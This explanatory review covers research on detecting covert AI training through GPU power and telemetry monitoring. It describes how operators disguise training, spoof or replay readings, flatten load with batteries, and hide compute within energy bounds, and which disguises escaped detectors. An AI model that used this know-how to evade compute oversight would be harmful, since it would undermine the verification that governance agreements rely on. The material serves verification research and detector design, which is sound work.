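Averaging a 0.9-hertz rhythm over half a second keeps 70 per cent of the variation, while averaging it over one second keeps only 11 per cent. At exactly 1 hertz, a one-second average removes all the variation, because every reading covers one full cycle.

The standard simulated meter takes 20 readings a second with no averaging and little noise. It also receives the power signal unchanged, with nothing between the chips and the meter to smooth it. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much general smoothing would weaken the line, but they tested detection only with equipment that suppresses one band of frequencies.

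### Following a drifting line

A detector that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency fails when the line moves, because the peak spreads out. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a line as it drifts:

1. The program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
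2. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency as strong as the median gets a value of 0, and one that is 2.7 times as strong gets a value of 1.
3. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The path earns the value of every frequency it passes through and loses one point each time it moves to a neighbouring frequency.
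4. It divides the total by the number of frames.

If L(k, j) is the value of frequency k in frame j, and N is the number of frames, the score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

where the maximum is taken over all possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds this maximum without checking every path separately.

A real line adds points to the path's score in nearly every frame, which outweighs the points lost by following the line as it drifts. With inference, the strongest frequency jumps around at random, and following it would lose too many points. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. The team set the threshold so that 1 per cent of five-minute windows from honest sites would exceed it.

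In tests with 200 windows of each kind, the tracker detected all the training windows when the line typically drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 per cent when it drifted by 1.5 hertz. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent without drift but only 23 per cent with a drift of 0.4 hertz.

Two readings a second were enough only if the meter averaged over no more than half a second and didn't filter out fast rhythms. Without filtering, these appear in the data as slower rhythms. A meter that filters them out would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover all the frequencies. Detection fell to 33 per cent at one reading a second and to 32 per cent with one-second averaging. The Summit records contain only one reading a second, which is too few for this method, and the ten-second averages Karimi and colleagues used would hide the rhythm completely.

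Equipment between the chips and the meter could also hide part of the signal. When the simulated equipment removed at least 90 per cent of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, the tracker detected only 45 to 63 per cent of the training windows.

### Hiding for a whole day

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator who knows how the tracker works. They tried eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. The disguises changed the timing of steps, the work in each step, the shape of the power cycle or the mix of jobs. The tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows at 43 of the 46 settings.

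Irregular timing hid at most 24 per cent of windows, and at that setting training took about 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work in each step was more effective. One version hid 55 per cent of windows without slowing the GPUs, and another hid 73 per cent.

This second disguise makes learning less efficient. The team trained a small language model with 30 million weights and measured how much more training it needed to make up for the irregular steps. The first version needed 267 per cent more computing and the second needed 93 per cent more, or 81 per cent after the team adjusted the training settings. These figures may be different for a model thousands of times larger.

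A training run that lasts for weeks also gives the verifier many chances to detect it. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so investigating every flagged window would produce about three false alarms a day at each honest site. The team instead combined the evidence from successive windows. They compared each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows from honest sites and calculated

p = (1 + number of honest windows with at least the same score) / 5,001

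and e = 1 / (2√p).

The verifier multiplies the windows' e values together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that scores higher than half of the 5,000 honest windows has an e of about 0.7, which reduces the product. One that scores higher than all of them has an e of about 35, so two such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm. If the windows at an honest site are independent, the chance of a false alarm there is at most 0.1 per cent, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest sites triggered an alarm within a day.

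The team then simulated 200 day-long runs with each version of the disguise. The combined test caught every run with the first version within six hours. With the second, it caught 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Longer monitoring would not have caught 25 of these 200 runs, because their scores were too similar to those of honest inference. An operator might therefore hide a run for months, but would need nearly twice as much computing and could not know in advance whether the run would escape detection.

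### Other causes of a regular rhythm

The false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent applies only to honest sites like the simulated one. A real site may run permitted work with a regular rhythm that looks like training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a repeating program unrelated to AI, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. The classifiers they used for this test, which combined several measures of rhythm and waveform, labelled each load as training in at least 97 per cent of traces.

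At least one of these causes exists in real hardware. The A100's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. The controllers on different GPUs should drift out of step, so in a large cluster this rhythm would probably be much weaker than the one from training. Inference that runs in a regular cycle could be a bigger problem, because servers that only run prefill, or that process a large backlog of requests in batches, may repeat the same cycle for hours.

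Some agreements might permit small training runs and ban only large ones. The rhythm alone doesn't show how large a run is, and the total energy gives only a weak limit on the amount of computing.

### The largest machines tested so far

The studies described here tested how well a detector recognises training on machines no larger than a single server with eight GPUs. Some of the tests on eight-GPU servers involved disguised training. The detector had separate readings for each GPU, so it didn't have to find one job in the combined power of many. Microsoft's measurements and the MIT recordings cover larger systems, but neither study tested whether a detector could tell training from inference.

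The most important missing experiment is to record a cluster's GPUs and its external meter at the same time while it trains a model. This would show how much of the rhythm passes through the power supplies and the rest of the building's equipment. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but don't yet have the hardware. They say any claim about what reaches an external sensor is a prediction until someone makes these measurements.

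Their simulation of training has some support because it builds on published measurements of GPUs and data centres. Its original developers found that it resembled public power traces, but they could not check it precisely because companies keep facility-level recordings private. The simulation of inference has less support. The team based it on how inference software schedules requests, chose the size of the fluctuations themselves, and did not compare the result with recordings.

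A realistic test would also need a representative mix of jobs. Vercellino and colleagues describe a public dataset from the Shanghai AI Laboratory with 880,000 job records from six months in 2023, covering the training, fine-tuning and use of language models. Researchers could use such records in place of the simulation's fixed set of eight background jobs.

The simulation also leaves out large energy stores. A battery that charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute could make the load look flat from outside. Data centres may smooth their load this way to protect the grid, so a verifier couldn't treat batteries as evidence of cheating. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the battery and the GPUs, or on the battery itself, because the battery would have to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the batteries were inside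 the racks, the verifier would need meters much closer to the chips.

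## What happened when the monitored party tried to hide?

Most of the accuracies reported for workload fingerprinting come from tests in which nobody tried to hide. A few studies also tested evasion strategies, which are changes to a workload meant to make it look like permitted work. They involve four kinds of opponent:

- a party that runs its work as usual and hides nothing
- an operator with a fixed disguise that the detector has already learned from examples
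- an operator whose disguise is new to the detector
- an adaptive operator, who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector in use

A detector's accuracy can vary widely between these opponents. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught only 6 per cent of the training that an operator disguised after studying it. After they retrained it on examples of that disguise, it caught 100 per cent.

### Countermeasures against architecture theft

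In studies of architecture theft, the model's owner is the party with something to hide. Xiao and colleagues discuss two countermeasures to their antenna attack but test neither. Jamming the signal, which spreads across the band from 5 to 6 gigahertz, would also disrupt Wi-Fi. Running dummy networks beside the real one would mask it but slow it down. They did measure the effect of a Wi-Fi access point, which was not intended as a countermeasure. At one metre, it reduced the accuracy of the estimated layer settings from 88.4 to 80.7 per cent. Kurian and colleagues, who attacked Google's Edge TPU, also suggest a countermeasure without measuring its effect.

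Maia and colleagues measured accuracy while running background work on the GPU as a countermeasure. Accuracy eventually fell below 50 per cent, but they had trained their classifier only on clean signals. They also assumed an attacker who makes no effort to get around countermeasures, so the test doesn't show how well an attacker would do after training on noisy signals.

They also tried adding operations whose results the network never uses. The classifier still labelled these operations correctly, but the reconstructed design was wrong because the signal doesn't show which results a network uses. The added operations slow the network in proportion to their number and size.

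### A disguise tuned against the observer

*NeurObfuscator* (2021) is the closest early example of an adaptive opponent. This tool helps a model's owner hide a network's architecture by changing the operations that the GPU runs without changing the network's output. It tunes these changes against its own copy of the attacker's method.

The tool first trains networks to predict layer sequences from profiler readings, as a thief would. It then searches for a disguise with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. Each candidate's score depends on how large the predictors' errors on it are and how closely its running time matches the owner's limit. The search usually settled after about 20 generations of 16 candidates each.

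With full profiler readings, the predictors made almost no errors on undisguised networks. On a disguised ResNet-18, the predicted layer sequence needed 44 corrections to match the true one, which has about 18 layers. This is a normalised edit distance of 2.44. The distance can exceed 1 because the disguise adds operations, which makes the predicted sequence much longer than the true one. The disguise increased the network's running time by only 2 per cent. In a separate test on a single layer with 64 input and 128 output channels, the predictors estimated 207 input and 93 output channels.

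However, the predictors had never been trained on disguised networks. In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) gave the thief a copy of the tool, so that the thief could disguise any number of known networks and learn from the results. They generated and disguised 2,000 networks, then used most of them to train a model like those that translate between languages. The model learned to turn the disguised layer sequence back into the original.

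Translation reduced the average edit distance from 0.62 to 0.2 on 200 test networks and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four well-known networks. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that the tool's changes follow a regular pattern, which a learning algorithm can pick up and reverse.

They then built a defence that chooses its changes at random. It makes 20 disguised versions of a network and keeps the one on which the original attack is least accurate. The average distance was 0.74 before translation and still 0.6 after it. Networks disguised this way took twice as long to run as the originals, compared with 1.37 times as long for those disguised with *NeurObfuscator*.

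Even a poor reconstruction of a network can help an attacker. Ahmadi and colleagues used reconstructed designs of VGG-11 to craft images meant to fool the original network. When they used the disguised design as it appeared, 0.3 per cent of the images fooled the network. When they translated the design first, about half did so against the older defence and 40 per cent against the random one.

Other defences either gave little protection or slowed programs down. Ahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random noise of 5 to 30 per cent raised the layer error only from 0.08 to 0.16. Hardware that conceals every memory access is effective but makes programs run about ten times slower.

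Hiding an architecture is easier in one respect than hiding training, because a model's owner succeeds if the thief recovers any wrong design, whereas an operator has to make training look like some permitted kind of work. But the thief in this study had the owner's tool and could generate as many examples of the disguise as they wanted, an advantage a verifier would rarely have.

### Five rounds with 20 families of disguise

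In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ways to disguise training, aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, and then retrained the detector on the results. They ended up with 20 families of strategies. The table shows the share of disguised training that different versions of the detector caught.

| Round and type of disguise | No disguises in training data | Detector from the previous round | Trained on this family | Trained on other families only |
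|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: changing how heavily the GPU is used | 6–96% | – | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2: using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3: making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4: combinations, on one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4: spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
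| 5: exploiting knowledge of the detector | – | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

When the detector had been trained only on ordinary workloads, its detection rate for disguised workloads ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the disguise strategy. Such training is therefore not enough to make a detector reliable against an operator who disguises workloads.

Once the training data included a family of disguises, the detector caught every case from that family. This required correctly labelled recordings of the disguise, which Rahman and Tajdari had because they wrote the disguises themselves. A real verifier would have to think of the disguise independently and record examples of it, since a successful disguise would look like permitted work.

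The table also contains only detection rates, which mean little without false-positive rates. Rahman and Tajdari give a false-positive rate for their whole collection but none for the detector in each round. After the last round, they collected more examples of ordinary language-model inference, which suggests the detector had trouble distinguishing it from the most recently disguised workloads.

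### How new were the unseen disguises?

The last column of the table is the most relevant to a verifier who faces an unfamiliar disguise. Rahman and Tajdari produced it by leaving one family at a time out of the training data and testing the detector on that family. The average detection rate was 95.2 per cent over the 18 families designed without access to the detector, and 92.2 per cent over all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly quote the detector's overall accuracy, 98.2 per cent, as this average.

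An operator would pick the most effective disguise, so the average detection rate across families is a poor guide to what they could achieve. Detection was below 90 per cent for five families, at 87.4, 87.3, 80.4, 59.1 and 42.6 per cent. The lowest rate was for LoRA training that someone who knew the detector had mixed with inference.

Many of the families left out also resembled families in the training data. Six of the 20 change how heavily the GPU is used, so when one of those six was left out, the detector could still learn from up to five similar families. One passage in the paper says the training data included all the other families, but another says it included only those from the same and earlier rounds.

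The choice of features may also have raised some of the scores. After the third round, Rahman and Tajdari gave the detector features based on accumulated energy and on how power and memory use change together. They later added features describing memory use early in a job, because one disguise's early memory use had fooled a previous detector. Even when that disguise is left out of the training data, the detector still has the features designed to catch it.

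A stricter test would fix the features and the training data before anyone designed the disguises. The second column of numbers comes closer to this than the fourth, because it shows how the previous detector did against new strategies, while the fourth comes from a detector that had already learned from earlier rounds. The lowest rates in the second column were 20, 48, 83, 71 and 6 per cent.

### An operator who knows the detector

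In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari let the operator examine the detector from round four for weaknesses. In some tests, the operator also used a copy of the detector to adjust the workload while it ran. Up to 94 per cent of the operator's training escaped detection. After retraining, the detector caught all of it, but caught 43 to 87 per cent when the family being tested was missing from the detector's training data.

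The experiment ended after the defender retrained the detector, so none of these figures measures how the retrained detector would do against an operator who had studied it. Rahman and Tajdari list more rounds as future work and say it is unknown whether someone with access could always defeat the detector.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. But an operator may not need the exact classifier, because they have released theirs along with code for the workloads, and an operator could record similar data and train a substitute. A verifier could keep its final version secret, but nobody has measured how well disguises tuned on a substitute would work against the secret version.

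The operator in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation also knew how the detector worked, and sometimes escaped detection for a whole day. Kimpson's signature check caught almost all the hidden training it was tested on, but that training used disguises fixed in advance. The two results therefore measure different things, in addition to one coming from a simulation and the other from a real GPU.

### Four disguises under a current probe

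Gargiulo and Kulp tested four strategies on the H200: breaking up the optimizer update, throttling the work, mixing training with inference, and mixing LoRA training with inference. They made ten recordings of each of their 17 models under each strategy, 680 in total. All four strategies were fixed in advance, and the operator didn't adjust them to the detector.

The study compared three versions of the detector. The first had no examples of disguised training, the second had examples of the three disguise strategies not being tested, and the third had examples of all four strategies but none from the model being tested.

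| Type of training | No disguises in training data | Strategy left out | Model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Update broken up | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttled | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

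Breaking up the update did not hide training at all, even though the update is the clearest sign of training in these recordings, so the detector must also have used other differences. For three of the four disguises, examples of other disguises were enough to raise detection to at least 99 per cent.

These examples may also make false alarms more likely, since adding them to the training data made Kimpson's forest flag all his permitted prefill.

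The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models. For LoRA mixed with inference, the interval from 48 to 88 per cent implies that detection rates varied between models with a standard deviation of roughly 42 percentage points. That is close to the maximum possible for rates that average 68 per cent, which is about 47 points, so the detector must have caught nearly all the recordings of some models and almost none of others.

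Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's higher sampling rate makes evasion much harder than with NVML telemetry. They compare their 48 to 88 per cent with Rahman and Tajdari's 42.6 per cent for the same broad kind of disguise. However, Rahman and Tajdari's operator had studied the detector and Gargiulo and Kulp's had not, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different models and proportions of training. A fair comparison would record the same disguised runs with both the probe and NVML.

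### A rule made for the hardest disguise

The added rule changes the forest's label from inference to training when it detects the deep, low-frequency dip in current that an optimizer update leaves. In the LoRA disguise, the update takes up only about 1 per cent of the five-second recording.

The rule raised detection to at least 98 per cent, even when the forest had no examples of this strategy. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after finding that the forest missed the strategy, so it was not new to the detector as a whole. They did not test the rule against an operator who knew about it.

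They set the rule's threshold at the lowest depth that left every ordinary inference and non-AI recording with its original label, so the rule could not add false alarms on those recordings. To estimate how many it would add on new recordings, they set the threshold on some of the recordings and measured false alarms on the others. The false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the detector without disguised examples, 2.5 points for the one with a strategy left out and 1.4 points for the one with a model left out.

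In continuous monitoring, the rule's 2.5-point increase in the false-positive rate would add about 430 false flags a day on a GPU that never trains, since a day contains 17,280 five-second windows. This assumes that the GPU's permitted work resembles the test recordings. A verifier could require several flags close together before raising an alarm, but it would then be more likely to miss updates that come far apart.

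### What hiding costs

A disguise that fools a verifier still helps the verifier if it slows training. To measure the slowdown, Gargiulo and Kulp compared the number of real training tokens the GPU processed per second with the number during ordinary full training of the same model. They published the reduction for four of the 17 models.

| Disguise | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B |
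|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update broken up | 55.8% | 54.7% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| Throttled | 39.1% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Mixed with inference | 56.2% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 48.1% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 69.3% | 64.7% | 61.9% | 33.8% |

If training slows by a share p, it takes 1 / (1 − p) times as long. The smallest reduction in training speed, 28.1 per cent, makes a run 1.4 times as long, and the largest, 69.3 per cent, makes it 3.3 times as long. To finish on time, an operator who would normally use 10,000 GPUs would need about 14,000 to 33,000. The detector caught the disguise with the smallest reduction every time.

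The disguise that was hardest to detect, which used LoRA, reduced the number of tokens processed in a given time by between 33.8 and 69.3 per cent. This understates the slowdown, because the comparison is with full training and LoRA is normally much faster. The figures also don't measure how much the model improved, and LoRA limits what a model can learn because it changes only a small set of weights. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the main loss was that the model learned less from irregular training steps.

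The loss could also be smaller than the table suggests. The inference in these experiments served only as a decoy, but a company with real customers would have to run some inference anyway. Its training run would still take longer, but the company would get some value from the inference.

Rahman and Tajdari say that mixing training with other work or idle time would be too expensive for the largest models. They don't report how much any of their 20 families of disguises slowed training, so their study doesn't show which would be affordable.

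Rahman and Tajdari found that some disguises increase power use elsewhere in the computer. They connected a desktop with an RTX 5080 to a plug-in power meter and compared its readings with the GPU's own. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary machine learning and scientific computing, but 180 to 230 watts under four families of disguise that kept the main processor busy. A meter at the wall records this extra load, but GPU telemetry doesn't. Rahman and Tajdari did not build a detector that combines the two sets of readings, and a server with many other jobs on its processor might hide the difference.

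### Are defenders favoured?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, especially when training uses several GPUs. Their results from the first four rounds support this. The lowest detection rate for an unseen family rose from 59 per cent in the first round to 80, 87 and 98 per cent in the next three, as the detector learned from more disguises. But it fell to 43 per cent in the fifth round, once the operator knew the detector.

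A long run would also give the verifier many chances to detect it. At the lowest average detection rate, 42.6 per cent, the detector would flag about 102 of the 240 windows in an hour. At the published false-positive rate, it would flag about seven on an honest GPU. A verifier could easily see that difference if the flags were spread evenly across runs. But the same average could also result from the detector flagging every window in some runs and none in others. The variation between models in Gargiulo and Kulp's data suggests that this can happen, and watching a run for longer would not help if the detector missed every window.

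The evidence is strongest for several GPUs, where the detector caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguises from families left out of its training data. However, the tests covered only four families, all variations on two ideas from the previous round, so the training data still included similar disguises. The operator also did not yet have access to the detector. A detector trained without any disguised examples had already caught at least 72 per cent, so these disguises were weaker from the start than many of those for one GPU.

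Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high rates partly to the data that GPUs exchange during training. On the servers they used, much of this data travels over NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the detector could only have learned its indirect effects, such as changes in power or activity. It is unclear how well the result would hold if an operator changed those effects.

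Nobody has repeated these tests across several servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on more machines to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication, but the connections between servers differ from those inside one. A larger system also gives the operator more ways to divide the work.

The disguises were also limited because Rahman and Tajdari wrote all of theirs in PyTorch, which let them rearrange and mix operations but gave them little control over how each operation ran on the chip. An operator who wrote custom GPU programs could change the kernels. Gargiulo and Kulp also leave finer control of the hardware to future work, along with disguises that keep the flexibility of full training. Both restrictions favour the detector, although writing custom programs takes skill and might slow training further.

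The setup also favoured the detector, because the defender responded last in every round and received labelled examples of the latest disguise. A real operator could test many disguises in private and use only the best one. The verifier could store its recordings and search them again with a better detector, but it would first have to discover what the disguise looked like.

Rahman and Tajdari have invited other researchers to attack their detector. An independent team with repeated access could test their claim much more rigorously than they could themselves. The dispute over *NeurObfuscator* shows the value of independent testing. The original evaluation found a strong disguise with little overhead, but within a year another team had removed about two-thirds of the layer error by training on examples.

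## Can the measurements be trusted if the operator controls the machine?

Rahman and Tajdari's reported accuracy of 98.21 per cent assumes that their classifier received only true readings. An operator who controls the machine's software could send false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could invent readings, or replay readings from permitted work while the GPU does something else. The classifier would correctly label a replayed recording of inference as inference, but the verifier would learn nothing about what the GPU was doing. Better training data wouldn't help, because the replayed readings are real measurements from an earlier time.

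Every accuracy figure based on software readings, including those from performance counters, depends on the same assumption. That assumption is much safer when a cloud provider is monitoring its customers than when a verifier is monitoring the owner of the machine.

### What the hardware would have to protect

Rahman and Tajdari say that when the operator controls the machine, their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings at every stage. The monitoring program must read the GPU's sensors through a path that the operator can't alter, for example inside a sealed part of the GPU's firmware. The machine must then sign the readings with a key built into the hardware. Each signature must cover a fresh random number, so that the operator can't resend old readings. Finally, the machine must prove that it is running the approved monitoring program, because the operator could otherwise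 install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Signed readings can be trusted only if the path from the sensor to the signing step is also protected. A signature shows which machine sent the data and that nobody changed them on the way, but the machine could still sign false values.

No GPU on sale appears to offer all of this. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson and colleagues) states that tamper-resistant reading paths and verified monitoring firmware "do not yet exist". According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed record of its use, and anyone with enough rights on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

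The H100 has a confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's program and data from the owner of the machine. According to Monfared and colleagues, this mode doesn't guarantee an accurate record of how the GPU was used. They also cite researchers who broke it at low cost, and note that NVIDIA doesn't claim it can resist advanced physical attacks. An operator who owns the building has the time and access these attacks require.

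### Checking the readings at the wall

A verifier could compare the GPU's reported power with the reading from a meter outside the computer. Rahman and Tajdari recorded both once a second during 49 runs on their RTX 5080 desktop, using a plug-in meter. Thirteen runs were undisguised, including one with the GPU idle, and the other 36 were disguised training.

In the undisguised runs, the two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.895, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The best-fitting line was

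wall power = 0.97 × GPU reading + 76 watts.

The factor of 0.97 means that each extra watt in the GPU's reading added about one watt at the wall. The 76 watts are the rest of the computer's load.

The fit is too loose to expose small falsehoods. If the GPU reports 200 watts, the line predicts 270 watts at the wall, but the typical error was 38 watts, so a reading from about 230 to 310 watts would be unremarkable. A verifier could average many readings, but this helps only if the errors cancel out, and some probably don't, because each program loads the rest of the computer differently.

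A large discrepancy would be easier to see but could have more than one cause. Some disguises keep the main processor busy, and only the wall meter measures the power it uses. An extra 100 watts at the wall could therefore come from the processor or from a GPU that reports less power than it uses.

Rahman and Tajdari's comparison shows that the GPU's power sensor is reasonably accurate. They didn't forge any readings, so it doesn't show whether a wall meter would expose an operator who did. The meter also checks only one of the nine readings their classifier uses, so an operator could report the right power and a false figure for memory use.

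### A probe that belongs to the verifier

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures electrical current without relying on the operator's software. The operator can change its readings only by changing the workload or interfering with the probe.

The verifier needs physical access to install the probe and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably a continuous presence on site. The probe also needs protection against tampering, and an agreement would have to require the operator to accept it. Kimpson, who used the same type of probe, assumes that the operator can't touch it. His results therefore don't show how hard it would be to secure thousands of probes in a working data centre, where staff regularly open and repair servers. Even if nobody tampers with the probe, its readings can be misleading if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the declared work as a reference.

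The probe doesn't record steady current, so it can't distinguish a constant draw of 300 watts from one of 600. It also doesn't measure voltage. A verifier therefore can't use it to calculate how much energy a GPU consumed, which is the starting point for estimating how much computing the GPU did.

In both studies, the coil surrounded only the auxiliary power cable. A plug-in card like this H200 can also draw current through the slot that connects it to the computer, and the coil would miss that current. This probably matters little for recognising the repeating pattern of training, but it would affect any estimate of total power.

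### Timed puzzles for an untrusted GPU

Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier could learn without trusting the computer or the GPU, and without attaching anything to either. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. They tested four kinds of puzzle. Three keep the GPU calculating, and the fourth checks whether a block of data is still in the GPU's memory.

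The memory puzzle works like this:

1. The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. On an H100, the block was 60 gigabytes.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends a new random number.
3. The GPU combines this number with data from the block in a long calculation. Each step determines which data the next step needs, so the GPU can't work out the answer in advance.
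4. The GPU returns a short result, and the verifier checks both the result and the delay.

If the operator has moved the block to the computer's main memory to make room for other work, the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly the amount of data fetched divided by the connection's speed. In 550 measurements on the H100, answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in main memory, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. They could still be told apart when the verifier was on another machine.

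A prompt, correct answer to the puzzle shows that the 60 gigabytes held nothing else. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, that leaves at most 20 for other work. At two bytes per weight, 20 gigabytes can hold a model with up to 10 billion weights for inference. Training also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight, so the limit falls to about 2.5 billion weights at the same precision. The puzzle limits the size of the model on one GPU but doesn't show whether the GPU is training it. An operator could also divide a larger model among many GPUs.

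A late answer doesn't identify the workload either. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion weights alongside the puzzle, the model pushed part of the block into main memory and the answer took longer. The model was running inference, which an agreement might well permit.

The other puzzles show only that the chip is busy. In one, the GPU searches for an input that gives a rare result, much as in bitcoin mining. On a T4, a smaller data-centre GPU, the search took longer when the chip was also running a language model with 7 billion weights than when it was running one with 1.1 billion, because the larger model left less of the chip free. Rahman and Tajdari describe this research as a way to detect training, but the competing jobs in the experiments were language models running inference.

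The puzzles that keep the GPU calculating use extra power and slow down legitimate work. Between challenges, the memory puzzle does little of either, but it takes up three quarters of an 80-gigabyte GPU's memory. It would therefore suit GPUs the operator has declared idle better than GPUs that serve customers.

Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. They also accept that another GPU of the same model could answer the puzzle. A verifier checking an agreement could not accept this so easily, because an idle GPU might answer while a different one was training.

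### How much computing can a true power reading hide?

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared computing could escape notice even if the verifier has a meter that the operator can't falsify. Their bound is on the amount of computing and doesn't distinguish training from inference.

The operator declares D operations over some period and secretly performs H more. If each declared operation uses r joules, each hidden one uses s joules, and the machine's overhead is B joules, the meter records

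E = rD + sH + B.

The verifier knows E and D, but not r, s or B. Multiplying zeros, for example, costs less than multiplying varied numbers because it switches fewer transistors. The verifier has to accept any total that an honest operator could produce, so there is no alarm as long as

E ≤ rₘₐₓD + Bₘₐₓ.

Substituting the first expression for E and solving for H gives

H ≤ [(rₘₐₓ − r)D + (Bₘₐₓ − B)] / s.

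The operator can hide the most by making r, B and s as small as possible:

H ≤ [(rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)D + (Bₘₐₓ − Bₘᵢₙ)] / sₘᵢₙ.

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. More declared work makes hidden work harder to detect from total energy but leaves less time for it, so the operator can hide the most work when the amount of declared work is intermediate.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100 GPUs. They assumed that the verifier can confirm the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the data. Overhead power ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, including a 5 per cent allowance for sensor error. The hidden operations that needed the least energy, on 8-bit numbers, took 0.51 picojoules each.

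At full speed, an A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42 per cent of this capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. For one second, the two energy budgets are:

| | Honest operator with costly data | Operator who hides work |
|---|---|---|
| 131 trillion declared operations | 287 joules | 144 joules |
| Overhead | 101 joules | 60 joules |
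| 361 trillion hidden operations | – | 184 joules |
| Total | 388 joules | 388 joules |

The meter shows the same total in both cases. The hidden operations take up the remaining 58 per cent of the second, and there are 1.16 times (361 / 312) as many of them as the GPU could do in the whole second at 16-bit precision. The ratio can exceed 1 because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

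The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, because there may be no real workload that reaches all the extreme values at once. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of workloads that drew nearly the same energy. One performed the declared work on data that takes more energy to process, and the other performed it on data that takes less and added hidden 8-bit operations. The largest hidden load that passed the test was 0.41 times the GPU's 16-bit capacity. The true limit on this hardware therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times that capacity, and even a hidden load of 0.41 would be a serious gap in an agreement.

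The hidden operations behind both figures multiplied zeros, so they did no useful work. Useful work would use more energy, so an operator could hide less of it. Other simplifications favour the verifier. The energy figures come from the GPU's own counter, which the team trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the supply line would also include cooling and power-supply losses, making the overhead less certain. The team gives no bound for a building with many GPUs.

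The bound also assumes that the declared work ran. If the operator in the example skipped it, 388 joules would keep the GPU busy with the lowest-energy 8-bit operations for the whole second.

### Why re-running the declared work helps

In the example, 143 of the 184 joules in which an operator could hide undeclared work come from uncertainty about how much energy the declared work should use. A verifier can remove most of this uncertainty by running the same work on the same data on a trusted machine and measuring the energy. The operator can then no longer claim that the data took much more energy to process than they did.

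Some uncertainty remains because no two machines are identical. The measured energy per operation agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent across several A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues allow for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. With this allowance, the uncertainty about the energy used by declared work in the example falls from 143 joules to about 7. Adding the 41 joules of uncertain overhead gives the operator 48 joules for hidden work, enough for 94 trillion operations, or 0.30 of the GPU's capacity. The worst case is slightly higher, at 0.34, because the operator can choose a different amount of declared work.

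| What the verifier has established | Hidden 8-bit work | Hidden 16-bit work |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus a re-run at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The last column is probably more relevant to hidden training, since Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit integers unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch. They lower the limit for 8-bit work to 0.059 by also assuming that the GPU is warm and that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two realistic language-model workloads they measured. But a verifier can't check what kind of work is hidden, so that figure depends on a guess about the operator's intentions.

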